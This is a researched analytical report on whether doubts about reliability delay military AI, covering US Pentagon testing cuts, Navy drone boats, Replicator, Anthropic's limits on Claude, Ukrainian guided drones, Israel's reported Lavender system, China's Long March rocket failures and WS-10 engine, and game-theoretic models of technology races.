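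Drones depend much more on sensor data, which false readiness reports affect far less. They are also cheap enough to test in large numbers. China may not be behind in swarms. Probasco and colleagues left most drone requests out of their study, so there is less evidence about what limits Chinese drones than about what limits the other two applications. While a drone has a working radio link, a person can check its choice of target, so imperfect recognition may be tolerable. When jamming cuts the link, the drone has to return or choose a target without that check.

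Assurance knowledge would probably be most useful to the PLA there, above all underwater, where radio hardly works and a vehicle on a long patrol can't receive permission to act. CSIS's researchers call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" for China's navy, and the PLA's requests show a strong interest in software that recognises submarines by sound. A rival's methods for testing such software could be very valuable to China, but to apply them the PLA would also need recordings of foreign submarines in many kinds of water, and its own researchers say underwater data is scarce.

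## Have unreliable systems delayed military AI in other countries?

Nobody outside the PLA can see why a Chinese prototype ends up in storage. American, Ukrainian and Israeli programs are easier to follow, so they allow a more direct check of whether a military with good reason to doubt an AI system delayed it, gave it a narrower job, or fielded it anyway.

### Early warnings about American testing

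*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) summarises RAND's 2019 review of how ready the Pentagon was to use AI on a large scale. RAND found that the testing methods of the time couldn't ensure that AI systems would perform well or safely. But it found serious weaknesses in all six areas it examined, including data, talent and organisation, and the summary doesn't rank them.

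RAND also estimated how long AI would take to reach widespread use. It expected up to five years for office tasks such as managing hospital records, five to ten for most tools that help analysts, and more than ten for most AI in weapons. It expected weapons to take longer because failures have serious consequences and because weapons have to work at high speed, with little computing power, in places the military doesn't control. If AI weapons arrive late, any of these could be the cause.

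The National Academies made a stronger prediction in 2023, that the US Air Force could not incorporate AI successfully without significant improvements in testing. At the time, the Air Force's AI projects relied on improvised test procedures, and it had not bought modern AI through the standard process for major programs. If the prediction was right, a military that adopted AI quickly while weakening its testing should run into trouble, and the Pentagon has since tried something close to this.

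### Fewer testers, faster adoption

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and made it harder to field the best systems quickly. According to Military Times (2025), the order would shrink the office from 94 people to 46. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a different count, by Congress's audit agency, GAO, of authorised civilian posts. Those fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. That makes nearly six programs for each civilian post, up from about two.

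Staff told GAO auditors that they now had more programs to cover, some outside their expertise, and that they worried more weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Former officials expected that the cuts could speed up fielding but would risk the loss of independent oversight at the Pentagon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

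Any speed gained this way comes from a lower acceptance threshold, not from knowing more about whether the weapons work.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), took a similar approach to AI. In its strategy, the department told the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and set up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. It also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A 1-in-100 standard requires 299 trials without a failure, which would take all 30 days at ten realistic trials a day. Tests with real crews don't run much faster than that, although automated tests of a chatbot do.

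The US still requires assurance, however. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for faster adoption but also required AI systems to be reliable and robust. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing the systems.

Weak testing has not kept AI out of American operations. The military already used Maven widely despite its poor accuracy in bad weather, and it used AI in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. So the National Academies were wrong if they meant that the US couldn't field AI without better testing. They may still be right that the US can't field it successfully without better testing, but that is hard to judge without error rates from the campaign.

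### Boats that crashed and drones that arrived late

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous drone boats off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit it and flew over its deck. A few weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, attributes both accidents to a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

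Unreliability does seem to have caused a delay here. The Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying autonomy software. But the boatbuilder BlackSea was still producing dozens of boats a month, so the Navy could end up with many boats but no software it trusts to steer them.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified March 2025 audit, found other obstacles. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and concluded that leadership turnover and shifting priorities had slowed the Navy's progress. Autonomous vessels also had to compete for money with submarines and aircraft carriers. In its largest autonomous ship and submarine programs, the Navy fixed all the requirements early, which made the designs hard to adapt later.

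The auditors were studying requirements, budgets and buying, so it isn't surprising that they found problems there, and they finished before the July crash. Still, the Navy had researched such vessels for decades and turned few of them into real programs, so the accidents of 2025 can't explain most of the delay.

The causes are even harder to separate in Replicator, which the Pentagon began in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that they had put thousands more on contract. Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) consider it a success because it changed how the Pentagon buys such systems.

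A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, found that some of the systems the Pentagon chose were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to build. Some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when they were chosen. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* reports that, according to the same investigation, the military was having trouble working out how to use some of the systems.

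Even if every Replicator drone had worked perfectly, the Pentagon would still have lacked the software to command them together and a way to build enough of them at an acceptable price. Unreliability contributed to the shortfall, but these accounts don't show how much of the shortfall better testing would have prevented.

The Pentagon's latest remedy is mainly organisational. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a target of October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The milestones Vincent describes concern a commander, career paths and legal powers, not testing. The Pentagon's leaders may think organisation is the bottleneck, or they may have started with it because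 it is the easiest bottleneck to address by memo.

Testing has continued, though. In February 2026 troops tried companies' small drones in combat-like conditions at Fort Benning. GovWin's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* (2026) reports that defence officials praised the results, while senators asked whether American factories could make reliable drones quickly enough.

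### A supplier that said no

In early 2026 Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without a person. He also said that without proper oversight such weapons couldn't be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei the Pentagon didn't accept.

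Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Parnell said this would stop Anthropic from endangering critical operations and possibly troops, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A senior official considered negotiating individual uses with the company impractical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

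Parnell's quoted remarks were about lawful use and the risk to operations, not about whether Claude was reliable enough. The dispute was largely over who gets to decide whether it is. A developer probably knows more than a general about how its model fails, but a general can't plan an operation around software that a company may forbid halfway through. If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, the restriction barely limited it at the time. But the Pentagon wouldn't put that into the contract in terms that satisfied Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that new contract language made "virtually no progress" on the issue.

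Amodei wrote that the military already used Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not slowed adoption. By his account, Anthropic's doubts had limited what the Pentagon could use Claude for but had not kept the military from using it.

Amodei's argument was about large general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply in the same way to a small vision program that keeps a drone pointed at a tank. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".

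### How guided drones reached the front in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots steer most small attack drones by video link, and Russian jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this autonomy raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

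The figures are rough, and better crews getting the better drones could explain part of the difference. Even at the upper end, one drone in five fails. Ukraine fielded the technology before it was dependable by most peacetime standards, because it was so much better than what the crews already had.

It also limited what the software had to do. The pilot still chooses the target, so the program only has to follow it for a short distance and doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

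At sea, Ukraine avoided most of the problem and got useful boats sooner than the US Navy by asking for less autonomy. Its drone boats are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, according to Dawn, and they have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command and may cost up to a few million dollars each. Remote control might not work in the Taiwan Strait, where China could try to jam the links.

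Russia may have given its software a larger role. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine's account is evidence that Russia was willing to use such a drone, but it doesn't establish how reliably the drone finds the right target.

### An error rate the army reportedly accepted

The clearest account of a military adopting an AI system despite a measured error rate comes from Israel, although it relies on anonymous sources and the army disputes it. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and judged about 90 percent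 of them correct. The army then approved it for wide use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target.

The army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, and that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers are right, a longer test would have made little difference. When 90 percent of a random sample of 300 are correct, the true rate is probably between 86 and 93 percent. The army would therefore have known roughly how often Lavender's results differed from those of army analysts, who could also be wrong. A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 mistakes. By the officers' account, the army fielded the system despite evidence that it made many mistakes.

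### War, price and the acceptance threshold

The last two columns of this table are judgements about each case, not findings from the sources.

| Case | What doubts about reliability did | What a failure puts at risk | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy drone boats | Delayed some of the autonomy software | An expensive boat and anyone near it | Low in peacetime |
| Replicator | Added to delays that also had other causes | Mostly a cheap drone | Low in peacetime |
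| Claude in fully autonomous weapons | Led the supplier to forbid the use | Troops and civilians | Low, if the Pentagon had no such plans |
| Ukrainian guided drones | Probably helped keep the software's job small | Mostly a cheap drone | Very high |
| Lavender | Apparently very little | The lives of people in Gaza | High, in the army's view |

Ukraine is at war and uses cheap systems, so it is hard to tell which does more to lower the reliability that militaries require. Replicator and Lavender help to separate the two effects. Replicator's drones were meant to be cheap, but the US was under little pressure to use them and most arrived late. Lavender's mistakes could kill people, but Israel was at war and reportedly approved the system within weeks. This suggests that war lowers the requirement more than low prices do, though two cases can't settle it, especially since Replicator had so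 many other problems.

War can also raise the threshold for reliability. Britain was fighting in Afghanistan when its new rules of engagement barred the use of Brimstone's autonomous mode. British forces had other ways to attack and a strong reason to avoid killing civilians, whereas a Ukrainian crew facing jamming might have no other way to stop an approaching tank. So the effect of war seems to depend on how bad the alternative is and whom mistakes would hurt.

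A low price can make up for low reliability. Suppose a cheap drone boat costs $250,000, an expensive one costs $2.5 million, and each can attack only once. If the cheap boat fails four times out of five, each hit costs $1.25 million on average, half the cost of a hit by an expensive boat that never fails. The cheap boat costs less per hit as long as it succeeds more than a tenth as often as the expensive one.

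This calculation only covers the cost of losing the boat. The Pentagon calls such systems "attritable", which, according to the Congressional Research Service, means they are comparatively cheap and the Pentagon is more willing to lose them. But a drone that hits a bus does the same harm whether it cost $500 or $50,000. A force can tolerate cheap drones that miss or crash much more easily than cheap drones that attack the wrong thing. This difference may not matter much over a trench line where nearly everyone is a soldier, but it matters a great deal over a city.

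These cases may misrepresent how often unreliability stops a system, because reporters cover crashes and weapons used in combat but usually don't cover programs that fail their trials and close quietly.

### Can combat replace testing?

A force that flies thousands of drones can quickly learn whether a new model is better. Suppose the old drones hit one time in five and the new ones seven times in ten. If a unit tries ten of the new drones and keeps using them if at least five hit, it will keep them about 95 percent of the time. If the new drones were no better than the old ones, it would keep them only about 3 percent of the time. The flights also take place under real jamming and against an enemy who adapts, conditions that testers struggle to reproduce.

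A force that uses more systems can test them against a stricter standard. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month. A 1-in-1,000 standard requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and a force flying missions at Ukraine's rate would reach that number of missions in about nine days.

But a single unit can easily overlook a rare failure. Suppose a fault makes a drone turn back towards its own troops once in every 1,000 flights. A unit that flies 300 drones has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it happen. Somebody has to combine reports from many units, and those reports are often incomplete. If jamming cuts the video just before impact, the pilot may not know whether the drone hit anything unless another drone is watching. If it missed, the cause could be the software, the wind or a weak battery.

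Knowing how to establish that a system is reliable helps here too. A force that records the software version, jamming conditions and result of every flight will learn much more from the same losses than one that doesn't. When engineers change the software, the force will also know which earlier results still apply.

Soldiers can also be harmed when they discover a fault in combat that a trial might have caught. According to the Office of Senator Warren, Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in the Vietnam War.

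The US hopes to get some of these benefits in peacetime. The Department of War wants to give troops AI and collect their feedback "within days not years". It also considers its two decades of data from military and intelligence operations an advantage that no other military can copy. But troops in an exercise don't face a real enemy, and much of that data comes from fighting opponents far weaker than China.

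The PLA has even less combat experience to learn from because it has not fought a war recently. A rival's methods for testing drones under jamming could therefore be more useful to China now than a few months into a war, when it would have thousands of its own flights to study.

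## What happened when China gained, or lacked, reliability know-how for rockets and jet engines?

China has received reliability know-how from a rival before. In the 1990s, failed Long March rocket launches destroyed several American-built satellites, and engineers from the satellites' manufacturers helped investigate. China also had Russian jet engines to study and copy, but it still took about three decades to build a dependable fighter engine of its own.

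### A diagnosis that nobody acted on

In December 1992 and January 1995, Long March 2E rockets lost two communications satellites made by the American company Hughes. Hughes engineers concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite as it climbs through the atmosphere, had collapsed both times.

After the first failure, the rocket's builders denied that the fairing was to blame. They added some rivets but didn't make the structural changes that Hughes suggested. A launch in August 1994 succeeded, but the fairing collapsed again five months later. In their critique, *The Cox Committee Report*, Stanford scholars Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) suggest that the builders couldn't admit fault publicly, for domestic political reasons and for fear of losing customers. A correct diagnosis therefore didn't help until the builders were willing to accept it.

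In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether such help had harmed American security. Its chapter on Hughes concludes that the company gave China the engineering information needed to find and fix the fairing's weaknesses. Hughes also helped correct Chinese models of the stresses on a rocket in flight and showed Chinese engineers how to diagnose a failed launch. US agencies disagreed about how much this might help China's missiles, but agreed that any benefit would be to reliability, not range or accuracy. The missiles China had deployed at the time didn't use fairings.

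### The broken wire that didn't explain everything

On February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B veered off course before it cleared the launch tower. It hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff, destroying a satellite built by another American company, Loral, and killing six people by the official count.

Within two weeks, Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the rocket's guidance platform. Insurers, who had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures, refused to cover the next commercial launch until outsiders had reviewed the investigation. China asked a Loral vice president to chair the review, and engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz joined, along with retired experts from other companies.

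According to the committee's chapter on Loral, also on GovInfo, the reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that April and May, and noticed that the broken wire didn't account for all the data the rocket had sent back. On May 10 a Loral employee faxed their report to China without showing it to the US government first. In it, the reviewers named two other possible faults, one in a part called the follow-up frame and one in a feedback circuit, and recommended tests to tell all three apart. They also recommended simulations with real hardware, stricter quality control, tougher tests of the electronics, and backups for any part whose failure alone could make the rocket fail.

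Nearly all of this was assurance knowledge. The reviewers showed China's engineers how to check whether their explanation of the crash was right, but didn't give them a better guidance platform.

The Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame around May 20 and finished about a month later. They traced the crash to bad joints between gold and aluminium inside an amplifier. In April 1997 they announced 44 corrective actions, including scrapping every remaining amplifier from the same batch. Their list from a year earlier, before the review, was much shorter and focused on the inner frame.

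### Would Chinese engineers have found the fault alone?

American agencies disagreed about how much the review helped China. The Defense Department thought it "very likely" led China to the true cause of the failure. An interagency team in 1998 concluded only that it may have helped China find the cause sooner, and was more worried that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures. The CIA, which looked only at the risk of missile proliferation, saw no significant transfer of missile know-how.

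A Chinese rebuttal reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) insists that Chinese scientists found the cause independently. A chronology in The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)* partly supports this. By late March, Chinese investigators had identified four possible faults. They ruled out three one by one, and in mid-May a simulation pointed to the follow-up frame.

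But mid-May was also just after the fax arrived, and according to the Cox report, the Chinese side had rejected the follow-up frame at the Beijing meetings two weeks earlier. The dates therefore fit both accounts. Lewis Franklin, who wrote the missile chapter of the Stanford critique, suspected that some junior Chinese engineers were already unhappy with the mismatch in the data. He agreed with the interagency team that the review may have sped up the discovery.

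That seems the most likely answer, but saving a few weeks may not have mattered much, since the Long March 3B didn't fly again until August 1997, more than a year after the engineers had found the cause. The review would have been far more valuable if it stopped China from settling on the wrong cause and losing another rocket, as had happened with the fairing.

The review was more immediately useful for the next commercial launch, in July 1996. That launch used a different rocket, an older Long March 3 with a different guidance unit, so the faulty amplifier didn't threaten it. The insurers still made their cover conditional on an outside review. This is an unusually clear example of missing evidence, rather than a known fault, holding up a launch. The launch succeeded, but the evidence was narrow. On the next Long March 3 flight, in August, the third stage shut down early, a problem outside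 the review's scope.

### Twenty-seven launches without a failure

Long March rockets flew 22 times from January 1990 to August 1996, and six of those flights failed completely or partly. They then had 27 successes in a row from October 1996 through 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 chronology, *China*. China Services Info's *103rd successful rocket launch breaks record* puts the official streak at 102 launches, ending in 2011, but that count includes a 2009 launch that left a satellite in too low an orbit.

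If six in 22 launches had continued to go wrong, the chance of 27 straight successes would have been about 1 in 5,400, so China's launches did become more reliable. The table shows how much of the earlier trouble the American companies are known to have worked on.

| Flight | What went wrong | Did the Hughes or Loral reviews cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991, Long March 3 | Third stage shut down early | No |
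| December 1992, Long March 2E | Fairing collapsed | Yes |
| January 1995, Long March 2E | Fairing collapsed | Yes |
| November 1995, Long March 2E | Excessive acceleration damaged the satellite | No |
| February 1996, Long March 3B | Guidance platform failed | Yes |
| August 1996, Long March 3 | Third stage shut down early | No |

Suppose China had fixed only the kinds of faults that the reviews covered, and other faults had kept causing failures in three of every 22 flights. The chance of 27 straight successes would then have been only about 2 percent, so something else must have improved too.

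This is partly because China changed which rockets it flew. The Long March 2E, which accounts for half the entries in the table, made its last flight in December 1995. Seven of the 17 launches from October 1996 to the end of 1999 used the Long March 2C, which had already flown three times that decade without a failure.

China also reformed how its engineers handle faults. Zheng, in *Independently Developed Systems Engineering of China Aerospace Industry*, describes a rule the industry adopted after the failures of 1996. Engineers must locate a fault, explain its mechanism, reproduce it, show that the remedy works, and check similar equipment for the same fault. The rule later became an international standard, ISO 18238. Zheng works for a Chinese aerospace institute and presents these methods as China's own. They may be, since the industry had already rewritten its procedures after a failed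 missile test in 1962. But its engineers had also just watched foreigners reject an explanation because it left some data unexplained, and they could have learned from that.

Johnston and colleagues think this example of rigorous analysis mattered more than any particular fact in the fax. They also credit the insurers, who forced China to be more open about its failures by refusing to cover a launch. If this is right, the most valuable assurance knowledge was a way of working, and China adopted it partly because a customer demanded it.

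It is much less clear whether any of this improved China's missiles, because China doesn't publish a comparable record of its missile tests. The Cox Committee judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system, among others, for a road-mobile missile. The interagency team thought this unlikely, and Franklin pointed out that such a missile has to survive road travel and harder acceleration. The Stanford scholars found no evidence in the committee's report that the accident investigations had led to the missile improvements it claimed.

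The legal settlements concerned whether the companies had permission to help, so they don't establish how much the help was worth. Loral agreed in January 2002 to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the charges, and was to spend about $6 million of it on its own export controls, according to USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). The Justice Department ended its investigation of the company, according to Loral's statement in SpaceNews' *Justice Department Declines Further Action*. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million, according to a State Department announcement carried by SpaceNews. Some of those charges concerned other dealings with China.

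### Thirty years on one engine

China began developing turbofans, the type of engine used in modern fighters, in the 1960s. It abandoned an early model, the WS-6, and went on to develop the WS-10. In November 2005, state-run media announced that the WS-10's design was final after two decades of work. Weng reported the announcement in *OLD JANE'S ARTICLE ABOUT WS-10* and warned that production problems remained.

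Those problems lasted for years. Erickson (2011) found that China's engine makers were struggling to keep quality consistent as they built more WS-10s, which made the engines less reliable and kept the air force dependent on Russia. In 2010 China revealed that the WS-10A would replace the Russian AL-31FN in its J-10 fighter. Shortly afterwards it ordered another 123 of the Russian engines, according to the military news site StrategyPage (*Chinese Engines Travel A Trail Of Tears*, 2014). Chinese officials said they couldn't build enough WS-10As, but StrategyPage blamed persistent reliability problems. Janes (2024), a defence intelligence company, also thinks reliability was probably the main obstacle to fielding Chinese military engines.

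An engine's working life matters as well as its chance of failing in flight. StrategyPage's *China Abides* (2014) reports that Russia's original AL-31 had a working life of 900 hours, which Russia later raised to 1,500 and then 2,000. At 200 flying hours a year, a fighter would use up a 900-hour engine in four and a half years and a 2,000-hour engine in ten. The working-life figures come from a single news site. Dependable figures for China's WS-10 are scarce, so it is hard to say how far behind it was.

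China worked around the problem much as a military that cannot fully assure its AI might. The WS-10 first appeared in 2004 in the J-11, which has two engines and so may survive the loss of one. The J-10 has only one engine, and it kept its Russian engine for longer. The unreliable engine therefore went first into the aircraft where a failure would do less damage, although the PLA may have had other reasons for this choice. Unreliability delayed the Chinese engine by many years. It delayed Chinese fighters much less, because China could keep building them with Russian engines as long as Russia was willing to sell and could make enough.

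By 2019 every new Chinese fighter was entering service with a version of the WS-10, according to StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020). The site attributes the long delay to insufficiently durable materials, inefficient designs and poor quality control. Better testing would have helped with quality control and might have shown the engineers earlier which parts wore out, but they would still have had to learn to make better metal parts. The difficult step in fixing the Long March 3B was finding the fault, after which engineers could throw away a batch of amplifiers, whereas the WS-10's engineers could know that an engine was wearing out too soon and still need years to build one that lasted.

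### Knowledge that isn't in the blueprints

China had an example to follow for the WS-10, which copied a lot of Russian technology. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) offers a general explanation of why an example isn't enough. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Modern weapons are vastly more complex, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work is experience that an organisation's teams have gained by solving thousands of small problems together. Scholars call this *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that people can't fully write down. A stolen engine drawing, for example, won't contain everything the factory's engineers have learned from failed parts.

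Complex weapons also leave very little room for error. Gilli and Gilli note in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, 100 fighters flying 100 times a year would have about ten engine failures annually.

Their argument is strongest for systems like fighters that depend on many industries. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many military technologies that spread between countries are much easier to master. The WS-10's eventual success also shows that lacking tacit knowledge slows a determined imitator without necessarily stopping it. But by the time China had learned to make such an engine dependably, the United States was flying a newer generation.

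The Loral review shows why it is difficult to limit what a rival learns. An expert can share know-how by pointing out which facts matter, and the State Department's rules recognise that an expert can provide a "defense service" using only public information. Giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who uses the same article to guide a technical discussion may need one.

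Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a related point about how rivals have cooperated on nuclear safety. A state can share a simple safety method by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires specialists to work together, which gives them more opportunities to reveal other information. For AI, the formula for how many failure-free trials a test requires is simple enough to share in writing. Learning which doctored images to try on a new missile seeker probably takes practice alongside people who have done it before.

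### How AI differs from rockets and engines

The WS-10's production problems would mostly not arise with software. A factory has to build every engine correctly, but a developer who has fixed a drone's recognition program can copy it to 10,000 drones. A lagging state that received a well-tested program could therefore field it much faster than a well-tested engine, provided it had suitable hardware and the conditions were similar.

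Copying software also copies its faults. Chinese engineers could scrap the bad batch of amplifiers, but if a recognition program mistakes fishing boats for frigates, every copy makes the same mistake. Finding such faults can still take a long time. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli use the example of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. That rate would mean 5,900 defects in every million lines, and a fighter has millions of lines. They argued in 2019 that would-be military powers had no shortcut to finding and fixing such problems in large defence projects.

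Some parts of the five-part rule that China's rocket engineers adopted are easier to follow with AI, and others are harder. Reproducing a failure is often easy, because testers who have saved the image that caused the error can run the program on it again as often as they like. Rocket engineers had to reconstruct a crash from 22 seconds of data and some debris. Explaining the mechanism is usually harder with AI, because a neural network has no single bad joint to replace. Engineers might retrain the network on new images, but they would then have to check that it hadn't become worse at something else.

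Conditions of use also change faster for military AI than for rockets. A rocket launched in 2011 met much the same gravity and winds as one launched in 1996, so China could learn from each flight in the streak. Even so, 27 launches without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 11 percent, and 102 show that it was below about 3 percent. An AI system may never build up such a record, because an enemy can introduce a new decoy, or developers can change the model, long before it completes 102 missions.

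This also limits what one review can achieve. The fax about the Long March 3B remained correct because the joints in the amplifier weren't going to change in response, but advice about a drone's weakness to a particular kind of jamming could be out of date within weeks. The PLA would need to learn how to find the next weakness itself, which is the part of assurance knowledge that is hardest to convey in writing.

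## Would a state that is behind wait for reliable systems?

Assurance knowledge can speed up fielding only if the lagging state is holding systems back until they are dependable. A navy that sends its boats to sea untested has no testing delay to shorten. Countries at war have fielded weapons that often failed, so states do not always wait for reliability. In peacetime, whether a state waits depends largely on how much it fears coming second and whether rushing would make that less likely.

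### When gambling pays

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this choice with two rival states competing over a technology whose failure could harm both. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, summarises the paper on its website. Each state can deploy a risky version now, or wait until it has learned to reduce the risk and perhaps lose the race by waiting. In the model, a lagging state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. One that is close behind and very hostile uses it for a chance at an advantage.

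To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the laggard would lose 100 points in a disaster and L points if its rival won the race. If it waits, the rival wins 80 percent of the time. If it rushes, the rival wins only 60 percent of the time, but there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. On average, the laggard loses 0.8L points by waiting and 0.6L + 10 by rushing, so it should rush if L is above 50 and wait if L is below 50, meaning it doesn't much mind its rival winning.

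If the laggard is much further behind, the rival might win 95 percent of the time when the laggard waits and 85 percent when it rushes, with rushing again carrying a 10 percent chance of disaster. The laggard's chance of winning is 5 percent either way, so rushing only turns some defeats into disasters. Rushing would make sense only if defeat were worse than disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

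The lagging state in this example knows how far behind it is, but real states often don't. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how such knowledge changes the risks that states take. In the paper's model, a state gives up one unit of performance for each extra unit of safety, and better performance makes it more likely to win. Its payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η, called enmity, measures how much the state minds losing.

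Suppose both states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster, s, is then

s = gap in capability / η

up to a maximum of 1. At this level the leader is just fast enough that overtaking it isn't worth the laggard's while. If η is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 can be completely safe. With a gap of 0.45 it accepts an even chance of disaster, and with a gap of 0.09 it accepts a 90 percent chance.

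If states keep their capabilities secret, each knows only its own. Weaker states then take more risk than stronger ones, and a lagging state may gamble when it would have given up had it seen the leader's strength. Openness therefore makes the race safer, unless even a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In response, the United States quickly built its own. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but don't try to catch up with nuclear powers whose lead is public knowledge. These cases illustrate the model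 but don't test it, and Argentina and Brazil may have had other reasons for restraint.

China may be in a similar position to the United States in 1957, since CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI. If the PLA's leaders believe they are behind and can't tell by how much, they may take more risks than the true gap would justify.

But Emery-Xu and colleagues don't expect even bitter rivals to cut many corners over a next-generation fighter or tank, because coming second does a state so little harm. An AI patrol boat is closer to a better tank than to the first atomic bomb. In their basic model only the winner ever uses the technology, whereas a navy that comes second can still field its boats a year later. The lower stakes and the chance to field boats later both make waiting more attractive in peacetime. But if the loser fields its systems too, they can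 also cause disasters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the race became more dangerous, partly because each state benefited less from its own caution.

### Models in which the laggard keeps racing

In some newer models, the laggard has less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an equilibrium in which the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of what is safe. They wrote about AI companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar case, which they call "Subversion", in a race between states towards superintelligence. The leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. When the two states are almost level and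 fear catastrophe less than defeat, both race.

These results depend on assumptions that fit most military AI poorly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety standard, so a follower adds no risk until it takes the lead. But a lagging navy's boat can ram a ferry no matter how good the leader's boats are. The model's follower is also racing to develop a technology, whereas a military can develop prototypes at full speed while refusing to field them.

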